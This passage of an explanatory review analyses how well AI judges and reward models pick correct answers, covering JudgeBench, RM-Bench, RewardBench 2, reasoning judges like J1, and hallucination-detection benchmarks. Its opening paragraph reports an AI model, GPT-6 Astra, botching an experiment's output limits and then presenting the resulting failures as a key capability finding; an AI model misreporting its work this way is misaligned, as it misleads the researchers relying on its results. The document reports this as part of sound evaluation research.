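That would also explain why very capable models still overlook their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models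 on Epoch's work tasks and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though that result alone doesn't show how well the models check their own work.

### Harder questions and fewer style cues

JudgeBench differs from older benchmarks both in its harder questions and in the matched style of its responses. Tan and colleagues ran five models on JudgeBench and on older benchmarks, with the same prompt and the same rule for contradictory verdicts. These are the results for LLMBar, which has a natural part and a part with traps, and for JudgeBench:

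| Judge | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 72.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 70.7 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.0 | 61.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66.0 | 37.9 | 33.1 |

The difficulty of the questions seems to matter more than the lack of style cues, at least for the stronger judges. All five judges did worse on JudgeBench, where style gives no help, than on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where style points to the wrong response. If the lack of style cues were the main problem, JudgeBench should be the easier of the two. For the two weakest judges, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

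Removing style cues probably still lowers scores relative to benchmarks where the better answer also looks better. But a judge that relied on those cues should do no worse than guessing without them, so their removal can't explain why judges scored lower than they would by solving the problems they can and guessing on the rest.

Selecting hard questions has the same limit. It lowers the share of problems a judge can solve, but the formula already accounts for that. An explanation of the remaining shortfall has to show why wrong answers are attractive to the judge.

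### Errors that models share

If a judge works out the wrong answer and one of the two responses gives that same answer, the judge will confidently choose that response. This is worse than guessing, and it happens more often if models tend to make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions with up to ten options. Judging by the number of questions, this was probably MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs. When two models were both wrong on this dataset, they chose the same wrong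 answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures. Random choice is a low baseline for this agreement, because many exam questions include one wrong option designed to be tempting, and people choose it too. The effect on a judge is the same whether the agreement comes from the training data or from the question.

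*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 study of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. The answer key could be wrong on some of these questions.

The effect on a judge can be estimated. Let $m$ be the probability that the judge's wrong answer is the same as the one in the wrong response. A judge that solves a share $s$ of the problems, follows its own answer when it matches one of the responses, and guesses when it matches neither, has a single-verdict accuracy of

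$$s + \frac{(1-s)(1-m)}{2}$$

With GPT-4o's solving rate of 54.6% and errors spread at random over nine wrong options, the predicted accuracy is 75%. With $m$ at 42%, it is 68%, close to the 66.7% that Norman and colleagues measured. Part of this agreement must be luck, because $m$ comes from many other models and from knowledge questions only, and GPT-4o should share more errors than that with responses it wrote itself. But the calculation shows that shared errors are common enough to explain most of the missing accuracy.

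Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for the others. The model used as the key overrated less accurate models because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. Adding judges gives only limited protection. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

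### Preference for one's own answers

A judge may also favour a response because it wrote it. Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers to try to separate harmful self-preference from what they call legitimate self-preference, where the judge prefers its own response and that response is correct. Each judge compared its own responses with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response to a mathematics problem and only one of the two responses was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time.

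The 97% is less reassuring than it sounds because most of the seven rivals were weaker models, so when only one response in a pair was correct, it was probably Qwen's. A judge that always voted for itself would therefore also look legitimate. The pairs in which Qwen was wrong and its rival right are a better test, and Qwen still preferred its own response in 86% of these in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. In such pairs, stronger judges were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own response, although they were wrong less often.

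This can happen without favouritism. If Qwen gets a problem wrong, it will probably make the same mistake when judging and prefer whichever response contains it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. Accounting for this baseline removed, on average, 99% of the measured self-preference in mathematics and 89% in code. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, seven of the eleven models still showed a significant self-preference. So most apparent self-preference in mathematics and code is probably ordinary error, while some of it on factual questions may be real.

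Even a real self-preference could have several causes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions familiarity and the possibility that a model treats a certain style as good, and therefore both writes in it and rewards it.

A judge's preference for a particular author can't favour either response in a JudgeBench pair, because GPT-4o wrote both. A preference for familiar text still could. If GPT-4o gets a question wrong on four tries out of five, the wrong response is more typical of its output, and GPT-4o may prefer it for that reason when acting as the judge. This is hard to distinguish from GPT-4o judging the wrong answer to be correct.

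The pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a better idea of how much a model's score drops when it judges its own answers. Three models that wrote neither set of pairs also scored lower on Claude's: Claude 3 Haiku by 1 point, Llama 3.1 8B by 4 and Llama 3.1 70B by 7. If the drop for Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of the three, roughly reflects the extra difficulty of Claude's pairs, then judging their own answers lowered Claude's score by about 12 points and GPT-4o's by about 4. The earlier estimate of 8 points each would then be too high for GPT-4o and too low for Claude. With samples this small, all these figures could be off by several points.

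### Wrong answers from stronger models

JudgeBench's responses came from one of the best models of 2024, and a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite figures showing that as the model writing the answers gets stronger, the share of wrong answers that a verifier without a reference rejects falls from 0.68 to 0.17.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on math problems, the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The experiment included only problems that every model generating answers had got wrong at least once in 64 tries, so the strong model's errors don't simply come from harder problems.

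The share of wrong answers a verifier rejects strongly affects how well it filters. If half of a model's answers are right and the verifier accepts all the right ones, rejecting 68% of the wrong ones raises the share of right answers among those it accepts from 50% to 76%. Rejecting 17% raises it only to 55%.

According to Zhou and colleagues, weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. An AI judge that looked for surface errors found fewer of them as the models writing the answers got stronger, which supports this explanation.

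The drop to 17% is probably an extreme case, because the verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models and may share mistakes and habits of reasoning. But Zhou and colleagues found the same downward trend in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers, so a shared model family can't fully explain it. They also compared separate models rather than tracking a single policy as it improved during training, although Gupta and Joshi cite the result when discussing what might happen in that setting.

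When the generator was strong, GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank, and neither model raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points.

### Explanations that rise and fall together

The evidence rules out some simple explanations for the low scores on JudgeBench. Favoring one model's writing over another's can't explain them, because the same model wrote both responses in each pair. Judges also scored lower than they would have by solving the problems they could and guessing on the rest, and neither the loss of style cues nor a lack of knowledge explains that gap. In coding, models fail to judge answers correctly even on problems they can solve.

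Shared errors and convincing errors are much harder to separate, because stronger models both agree more on their mistakes and present them more coherently. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models accepted more of their own wrong answers, which either kind of error could explain. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This seems to favour shared errors, but two strong models' solutions may resemble each other only because both are clear and orderly. The decline that Zhou and colleagues found for nearly all verifiers, including weak and unrelated ones, fits convincing errors better. But Kim and colleagues found that unrelated models share many mistakes too.

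JudgeBench adds to the problem by selecting questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong. Other models are more likely to make the same mistakes on these questions, so the selection increases both difficulty and shared errors.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. For each pair, a researcher would record the judge's own answer before showing it the responses, then look only at the pairs where that answer is wrong. If shared errors are the main cause, the judge should do worse than guessing when its answer matches the wrong response, but not when it matches neither. If wrong answers are convincing in themselves, it should do worse than guessing in both cases. Tan and colleagues collected both solutions and verdicts from four models but report only the totals for each, which aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

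## What reasoning before the verdict changed, and where scores stand in 2026

If judges fail because they can't solve the problem, models that solve more problems should judge better. Reasoning models were an early test of this. They write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which lets them try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

### One prompt, more thinking

Tan and colleagues gave several reasoning models the same JudgeBench prompt that had earned GPT-4o 56.6%. They kept their scoring rule, with one verdict in each order. These are the results, in per cent:

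| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

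The three o3-mini rows are the clearest evidence because they differ only in the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. The other models also differ from GPT-4o in size and training data, so reasoning may not explain all of their lead. At high effort, o3-mini judged 36 more of the 350 pairs correctly than at low effort. The gain was 20 pairs in reasoning, seven in coding, seven in knowledge and two in mathematics.

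A gain of seven out of 154 knowledge pairs is small. DeepSeek-R1 even scored lower on these pairs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 62.3% without this kind of reasoning. More reasoning helps a judge eliminate possibilities in a logic puzzle, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as one about jaw muscles.

Coding had been unusual because 2024 models judged programs much worse than they wrote them, probably because they didn't trace both programs step by step. A reasoning model can do this before giving its verdict, and o3-mini at high effort judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

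### How J1 learns to judge

OpenAI and DeepSeek trained these models to solve problems. In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta applied the same kind of training to judging answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a task with a checkable answer, and picking the better of two responses qualifies if the developer already knows which one is better.

J1 trains on 22,000 pairs, none of them labelled by people. In 5,000 mathematics pairs, the rejected response doesn't match the known answer. The other 17,000 pairs start from real user requests in WildChat. A language model writes a distorted version of each request and answers it, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original request. This method resembles LLMBar's use of neighbouring instructions, so most of J1's training data is about following the request rather than getting facts right.

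The judge is trained with GRPO. It sees each pair of responses in both orders within one batch and writes out its thoughts before each verdict. One reward gives 1 for each correct verdict, and another gives 1 only if the verdicts in both orders are correct. The second discourages position bias, because a judge that always picks the first response never earns it.

Although these rewards depend only on the verdict, the models learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer, compare the responses with it and check them again. This is further evidence that judging a hard answer usually involves solving the problem.

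Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that rates one response at a time from 0 to 10. Training rewards it for rating the chosen response in a pair higher than the other, so it learns to rate without any human ratings.

The first four models below share a 70B Llama base. JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders of the responses, while RM-Bench uses one random order.

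| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6 | 69.5 |
| The same, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 46.0 | 80.8 |
| EvalPlanner: J1's data, trained with DPO | 56.6 | 82.1 |
| J1 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | 88.6 |

A model trained to imitate R1's reasoning, but not to judge, improved by 11 points on RM-Bench, compared with 13 for J1. It did not improve on JudgeBench. One possible reason is that its reasoning leads to different verdicts when the order of the two responses is swapped, which only JudgeBench's scoring rule penalises.

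J1 judged 12 more pairs correctly than EvalPlanner on JudgeBench and was barely ahead on RM-Bench, so reinforcement learning improved only slightly on DPO at this size. It made more difference at 8B, where J1 scored 42.0% on JudgeBench and EvalPlanner scored 30.2%. R1, which is almost ten times the size of the larger J1, beat it on both benchmarks without any special training as a judge. General problem-solving ability seems to have mattered more than specialised training.

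J1 did beat R1 on the first RewardBench, 93.3% to 90.6%. But Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which version of J1 to keep, which gives J1 a slight advantage there.

### Reasoning or more preference data

A conventional reward model outputs a score in a single pass, without reasoning first. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a family of reward models that do reason first, and its RM-Bench results show where this helps. The two RM-R1 models below start from Qwen models already trained to imitate R1.

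| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, number only | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 89.0 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1 7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 75.9 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, number only | 69.5 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 91.9 | 78.0 | 54.9 | 67.3 |
| RM-R1 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 89.5 | 76.7 | 83.9 |

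The small RM-R1 was 23 points better than the small Skywork model in mathematics, about the same in code, and worse in chat and safety. The large RM-R1 was better than the large Skywork model in all four areas, by 37 points in mathematics but only 5 in chat. The wrong answers in chat contain planted factual errors, so the weak results there fit the weak gains on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs.

Reasoning also reduced the influence of style. The gap between easy and hard accuracy was 42 points for the small Skywork model and 8 for the small RM-R1. It was 23 points for the large Skywork model and 13 for the large RM-R1. A judge that has worked out its own answer presumably relies less on headings and bullet points.

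The reasoning models needed surprisingly little training data. Whitehouse and colleagues compare J1 with conventional reward models on PPE Correctness, the set of pairs from existing tests. The 8B version of J1 scored 59.2% after training on 22,000 pairs, while ArmoRM scored 61.2% after training on a million.

Writing an explanation doesn't always make a reward model more accurate. DeepSeek trained two 27B reward models with 237,000 preference pairs each. The one that outputs only a number scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, while DeepSeek-GRM, which writes critiques, scored 59.8% despite also training on 1.27 million examples of judging. Combining 32 of DeepSeek-GRM's judgments with the help of another model raised its score to 63.2%, still below the number-only model.

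Reward models that output only a score can also improve a great deal with enough data. In 2025 Skywork trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million preference pairs. None has more than 8 billion parameters, yet on release they led seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and the best passed 90% on RM-Bench. Reasoning is therefore one way to score high on these benchmarks, but it isn't required. Collecting and curating that many pairs is expensive, but the finished model costs much less to run than one that writes hundreds of words per verdict.

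### Getting more from a judge without retraining it

Some of the gains of 2026 came from asking existing models differently. Lail and Markham tried this on RewardBench 2, with the judge's extended reasoning switched off. Averaging eight ratings of each response worked best, raising GPT-5.4's score by about 10 points, partly by breaking ties.

They also added one domain-specific sentence to the prompt. For factuality, it tells the judge to focus on whether the response is factually correct. With a single rating, this sentence raised GPT-5.4's score by 3 points at almost no cost. The costs below are multiples of the cost of one GPT-5.4 rating per response.

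| Judge | Eight ratings | Eight ratings and the added sentence | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.2 | 81.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 1.3 |

Eight ratings cost less than eight times as much as one because the provider charges only once for reading the prompt. About 70% of the benefit came with the first three ratings. Lail and Markham's headline gain of 13.5 points compares Haiku at its best with a single rating from Sonnet. Measured before and after on the same model, the gain was 11.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 11.1 for Sonnet.

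The added sentence tells the judge what the item is testing, which a developer scoring ordinary conversations would have to work out first. It also lowered the score in one case. With eight ratings, Sonnet fell from 89.0% to 75.3% in mathematics, a loss of 25 problems out of 183, when the prompt told it to check that the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. Perhaps Sonnet marked down correct answers with untidy reasoning, but Lail and Markham don't investigate this.

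Two other methods weren't worth the money. Showing the judge an already rated example helped slightly when the judge gave one rating and not at all when it gave eight. Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model did worse than averaging ratings from a small one. Lail and Markham conclude that the successful methods reduce noise and don't give the judge new abilities.

Morandi tried staged prompting on JudgeBench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taking one verdict per pair. The starting prompt allowed only a letter as the answer. In the staged version, the model explained the topic as if to someone unfamiliar with it, looked for gaps in the explanation, simplified it and then judged the pair. The model did this ten times, and a final call used all ten attempts to produce the verdict.

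| Method | Accuracy | Gain over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 64.6% | |
| One staged attempt | 74.0% | 9.4 points |
| Majority of ten attempts | 77.7% | 3.7 points |
| Final call reads all ten | 78.6% | 0.9 points |

Two thirds of the gain came from the first step, in which the model began writing out its working. The teaching format may not matter much. Morandi reports that it beat three alternatives, including "let's think step by step", by 3 to 7 points, but on 50 pairs that is a difference of only two to four pairs. The benefit of the last step is also doubtful. Morandi says the final call was right on 18 of the 24 pairs where it disagreed with the majority. That would put it 12 pairs ahead, but the accuracies above put it at most three ahead.

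The letter-only prompt used about 5 output tokens per pair, one staged attempt about 480, and the full procedure about 6,500. Morandi's cost estimates of 4 and 47 times the original are far too low to match these output token counts. The time per pair rose from about 1 second to 13. One staged attempt looks like the best tradeoff for most purposes.

A third approach gives the judge a checklist, or rubric, written for the particular prompt. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics from earlier methods were repetitive and long, most with at least seven items. Deleting some of the items from the training data barely changed accuracy.

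Their method starts from pairs of responses with known labels. A large model analyses each response and must quote the passages that support its analysis. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference between the two. They keep the rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the right response. They train a small model on 3,000 such examples to write rubrics for new pairs, and a separate judge applies them.

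With an unmodified 8B judge, this method scored 86.1% on RM-Bench and 81.1% on the hard comparisons. Training the judge as well made no real difference at that size. The rubric writer still needs training, and each comparison takes two model calls instead of one. It is also unclear how much the rubrics contributed to the score, because BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a reasoning reward model of the same size in the *CDRRM* comparison, scored 85.0% overall without them, though it did 5 points worse on the hard comparisons.

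### Which suites still separate the best systems

These are some of the highest recent scores, with the rule behind each.

| Suite | Scorer | Score | Date | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | Early 2025 | Right in both orders, or right once and tied once |
| JudgeBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, staged prompting | 78.6% | May 2026 | One verdict, right |
| RM-Bench | DeepSeek-R1 | 88.6% | July 2025 | One random order |
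| RM-Bench | CDRRM 14B | 87.6% | March 2026 | Average of easy, normal and hard |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2% | June 2025 | Six domains weighted equally, part credit for ties |
| RewardBench 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5, eight ratings and added sentence | 85.8% | Mid-2026 | Five domains, every prompt weighted equally, ties wrong |

All of these judges are weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the table probably understates what a current judge can do. The 93.5% that *JudgeProfile* lists for JudgeBench is a better indication. That score has a margin of error of 2.6 points either way. A judge with that score gets about 23 of the 350 pairs wrong, and some of those pairs may be mislabeled. JudgeBench as a whole is therefore close to saturated, and its coding part has been since 2025.

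The average score on RM-Bench is close to saturated too. The safety part never separated good reward models very well, and the easy comparisons no longer do, since a reward model from 2024 already got 89% on them. The hard comparisons are still informative. CDRRM's best model scored 83.4% on them, while INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large model that outputs only a number, scored 44.8% despite doing better on the easy comparisons.

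RewardBench 2 has the most room for improvement. Haiku reached 94.0% in safety but 68.1% in precise instruction following. Its overall result was 85.8%, which would fall to 84.0% if the five domains were weighted equally, as the official score weights its six. The missing domain, Ties, could raise or lower that figure. Lail and Markham switched reasoning off, so a judge that reasons first might already do better.

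### Harder choices

JudgeBench-Pro, the 2026 set with rewritten wrong answers, is the most direct successor to JudgeBench. Four of five strong models fell back to chance on it. Other new benchmarks test choices about what to do next instead of right and wrong answers.

*The Tasteful Agent* (September 2026) tests models on forks in long engineering and research tasks. Its questions are of two kinds, parallel and detour, and each is shown in two presentations. On the parallel questions, 14 models averaged 58.1% in engineering and 50.9% in research. On the detour questions, they averaged 35.9% in engineering and 50.8% in research. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and many were run at high reasoning effort.

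Averaged over research and engineering, scores were 11 points higher on the parallel questions than on the detour ones. The two subjects differed by only 4 points. As with the older suites, the score depends heavily on how the benchmark builder makes the wrong option.

### Choosing between research proposals

JudgeBench became easier as models got better at working out the answer. It's less clear that more thinking helps when there is no answer to work out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in August on pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with an experienced researcher's preference.

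Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched one another's 53% of the time, about what chance would give. When a researcher still felt strongly confident in a judgment after the discussion, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgments, and only if the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least 2 points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

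The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, averaged over both orders, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Random guessing on 92 pairs could easily produce a score anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the real range is probably wider because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Even the best result is therefore only weak evidence of skill.

Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. None of the other four models tested this way improved consistently, unlike o3-mini on JudgeBench.

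Two of the models' faults have also appeared on other benchmarks. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

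The labels are weak evidence that models have poor research judgment. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the raters nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The raters had 90 minutes for the proposals to five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. Their preferences also don't measure whether the research would have worked.

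## Detecting factual errors and hallucinations

Most factual claims, unlike research proposals, have a right answer that someone could look up. Judges still struggle with them because longer reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned. A developer can put a document containing the date in the prompt, but the judge may then check whether the response agrees with the document rather than whether it is true.

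### True, or supported by a document

Researchers use "hallucination" both for fluent but false statements and for statements that the supplied document doesn't support. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a passage that says water has a smell. A model's summary saying that water is odorless would be true but unsupported, whereas one that repeated the passage's claim would be supported but false.

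More ordinary cases involve extra detail. If the question is who painted the Mona Lisa and the reference answer is "Leonardo da Vinci", a model might reply "Leonardo da Vinci, who was born in 1452". The date is correct, but it isn't in the reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two tests formally. Let $R$ be the reference and $c$ a claim in the answer. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts the claim. An answer fails the test of support if it contains any claim with

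$$R \not\models c$$

and it fails the test of truth if it contains any claim with

$$R \models \neg c \quad \text{or} \quad (c \text{ is specific and false})$$

The Leonardo answer passes the test of truth but fails the test of support. The odorless water example would fail both, because the truth test counts any contradiction of the reference as an error. That rule makes sense when the reference is a trivia answer key, but less so when it is a passage that may be wrong.

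To see how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to short factual questions from three small open models. One person labelled them all for truth, and a second person's labels for 300 of them agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). Several AI judges then looked for errors, once with a prompt about support and once with a prompt about truth. The truth prompt explains that information missing from the reference isn't automatically an error. These are the totals for two of the judges:

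| Judge and prompt | Correct answers flagged, of 499 | Faulty answers missed, of 401 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support | 381 | 4 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.4, truth | 76 | 47 | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support | 84 | 43 | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, truth | 54 | 58 | 87.6% |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 did little better than a judge that never flags anything, which would score 55.4%. This doesn't mean it judges badly, because many of its false alarms may be correct verdicts about support, which the human labels don't cover. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same prompt more loosely. Swapping one judge for another can therefore change what a test measures, even with the same prompt.

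The accuracy of 86% to 88% with the truth prompt dates from October 2026, so it is a fairly recent indication of what judges can do. It may overstate their ability, because the answers came from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger models' mistakes tend to be harder to spot.

### Two models as the source of truth

RewardBench 2's factuality domain has 475 prompts and tests whether a scorer can pick the one accurate response out of four without a reference document. Nine models wrote the responses, in which some errors arose naturally and others are subtle ones the models were instructed to make.

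Malik and colleagues used language models to label the responses, whereas people checked the planted errors in RM-Bench's chat part. GPT-4o marked each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped the responses into sets of four. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate response in each set, and discarded the roughly 30% of sets where it didn't pick the one GPT-4o had marked as accurate.

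This is partly circular, since an error that both models miss can't enter the test as an error and can even enter as the right answer. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows ChatGPT giving July 4, 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, although most of the signing took place on August 2. If GPT-4o and Claude both made this common mistake, a response with the wrong date could become the chosen one, and a judge that preferred the correct date would lose a point. Requiring two models to agree helps only to a degree, because different models often make the same mistakes.

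Claude's check also confirms only that the chosen response looks like the best of four. It doesn't establish that this response is free of errors or that the other three contain any.

In 2025, GPT-4o scored 56.8% on this domain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.3% and GPT-4.1 82.9%. The first two scores are odd because both models had helped label the data. Claude had picked the labelled response in every set that was kept, and the same version of GPT-4o had called the chosen responses accurate and the others inaccurate. When labelling, the models had to assess accuracy, but as judges they had to pick the best response or rate each one. They may have traded accuracy against other qualities, in which case the domain partly measures how much weight a judge gives to accuracy. Tied ratings and random variation could also explain some of the gap between their labelling and their judging.

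Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference sets, one from Skywork and one from Tülu 3, which consists of 270,000 preferences supplied by GPT-4o. For each of five base models, training on the Tülu set gave a factuality score 8 to 13 points higher than training on the Skywork set. Here too, it is unclear whether the Tülu data teaches reward models to recognise errors or to agree with GPT-4o, even where GPT-4o misses errors.

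The labels are probably not mostly noise, though. Scores on this domain track best-of-N results more closely than scores on the other five domains do, and most of those best-of-N results come from tests with their own answer keys. A human check of about a hundred items would give a much better estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### Choosing between two answers to a document

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests whether judges can pick the response better supported by a document. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a document and either a question about it or a request to summarise it. In one example, the question is who has the first pick in the NBA draft, and the document covers the 2015 draft, in which Minnesota had it. Both responses name Minnesota, but the worse one adds a claim about the 2018 draft that isn't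 in the document.

A response can be better supported but less complete than its rival, so Xu and colleagues fix the order in which the criteria apply:

1. If one response refuses to answer and the other doesn't, the refusal wins only if the document lacks the answer.
2. If both give an answer, the one that keeps to the document wins.
3. If both keep to the document equally well, the more complete one wins.
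4. If they are also equally complete, the more concise one wins.

Each of the eight splits tests one step and has about 250 pairs. The metric is consistent accuracy with no credit for ties, so guessing at random each time scores 25%. The table shows o1, which had the highest average, and SFRJudge-70B, the best of the fine-tuned judges. It also includes a 7B version of the detector from *MiniCheck* (2024), which estimates the probability that a document supports a text.

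| Split | Right response | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | MiniCheck 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable question | Answers | 96.0 | 87.6 | 93.6 |
| Refusal, unanswerable question | Refuses | 48.4 | 32.4 | 20.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | Keeps to the document | 84.4 | 60.8 | 83.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | Keeps to the document | 59.2 | 54.8 | 70.4 |
| Completeness, questions | Covers more | 48.4 | 40.8 | |
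| Completeness, summaries | Covers more | 63.7 | 53.4 | |
| Conciseness, questions | Adds nothing extra | 15.3 | 44.7 | |
| Conciseness, summaries | Adds nothing extra | 27.0 | 36.1 | |
| Average | | 55.3 | 51.4 | |

The average of 55.3% understates how well o1 detects unsupported claims, because it includes two splits that test conciseness. Without them, o1 averages about 67%. Its worst result, 15.3%, is on conciseness, where the wrong responses average 281 tokens and the right ones 116. Xu and colleagues made some of these wrong responses by inserting quotations from the document. Many users would welcome the quotations, so o1 may have judged the responses by a different standard from the benchmark's.

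The refusal splits show a more serious fault. Skywork's 70B judge scored 82.4% on answerable questions and 11.2% on unanswerable ones, fairly close to the 100% and 0% that a judge would get by always preferring a substantive answer. Training a policy on such verdicts would teach it to make up an answer when the document doesn't contain one. Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the judges may have caused the preference for substantive answers.

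On faithfulness, o1 scored 25 points lower on summaries than on questions. The documents to be summarised are about four times as long as those used for the questions. The errors also come from different sources: people found the summary errors in existing model output, while a language model wrote many of the question-answering errors on request. As in RewardBench 2, natural errors may be harder to detect.

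MiniCheck did better than o1 on the summaries, but the scores aren't directly comparable because MiniCheck, like a reward model, scores each response separately and would earn 50% by guessing. Still, it is impressive that such a small model comes anywhere near o1 at judging whether a response is supported.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether six judges reached their correct verdicts for the right reason. They used GPT-4o to read the judges' explanations, and counted a verdict as correct only if it was based on the right criterion. This lowered consistent accuracy by about 20 points on average. Most of the drop came from verdicts on completeness and conciseness, while verdicts on faithfulness were generally based on the right criterion. The size of the drop is uncertain because GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the benchmark.

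Long texts made the task harder. With documents of over 1,000 tokens, six of the stronger judges averaged 64% on very short responses and 21% on responses longer than 256 tokens. Some of this drop probably comes from the conciseness split for questions, which has the longest responses and some of the lowest scores.

### One response at a time

A system that answers customers' questions usually has only one response to check, so many benchmarks require a verdict on a single response or sentence. The meaning of a score then depends heavily on the share of items that contain an error.

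| Suite | What the judge assesses | Source of the labels | Share with an error | Metric | Score without skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, generated part | A response | ChatGPT wrote the errors | About 50% | Accuracy | 50% |
| HaluEval, general part | A response | Three people | 19.5% | Accuracy | 80.5%, by never flagging |
| RAGTruth | A response, or the exact words | Two people, or three if they differ | 43.1% | F1 | About 60%, by always flagging |
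| LLM-AggreFact | A sentence | People, in ten datasets | Varies | Balanced accuracy | 50% |
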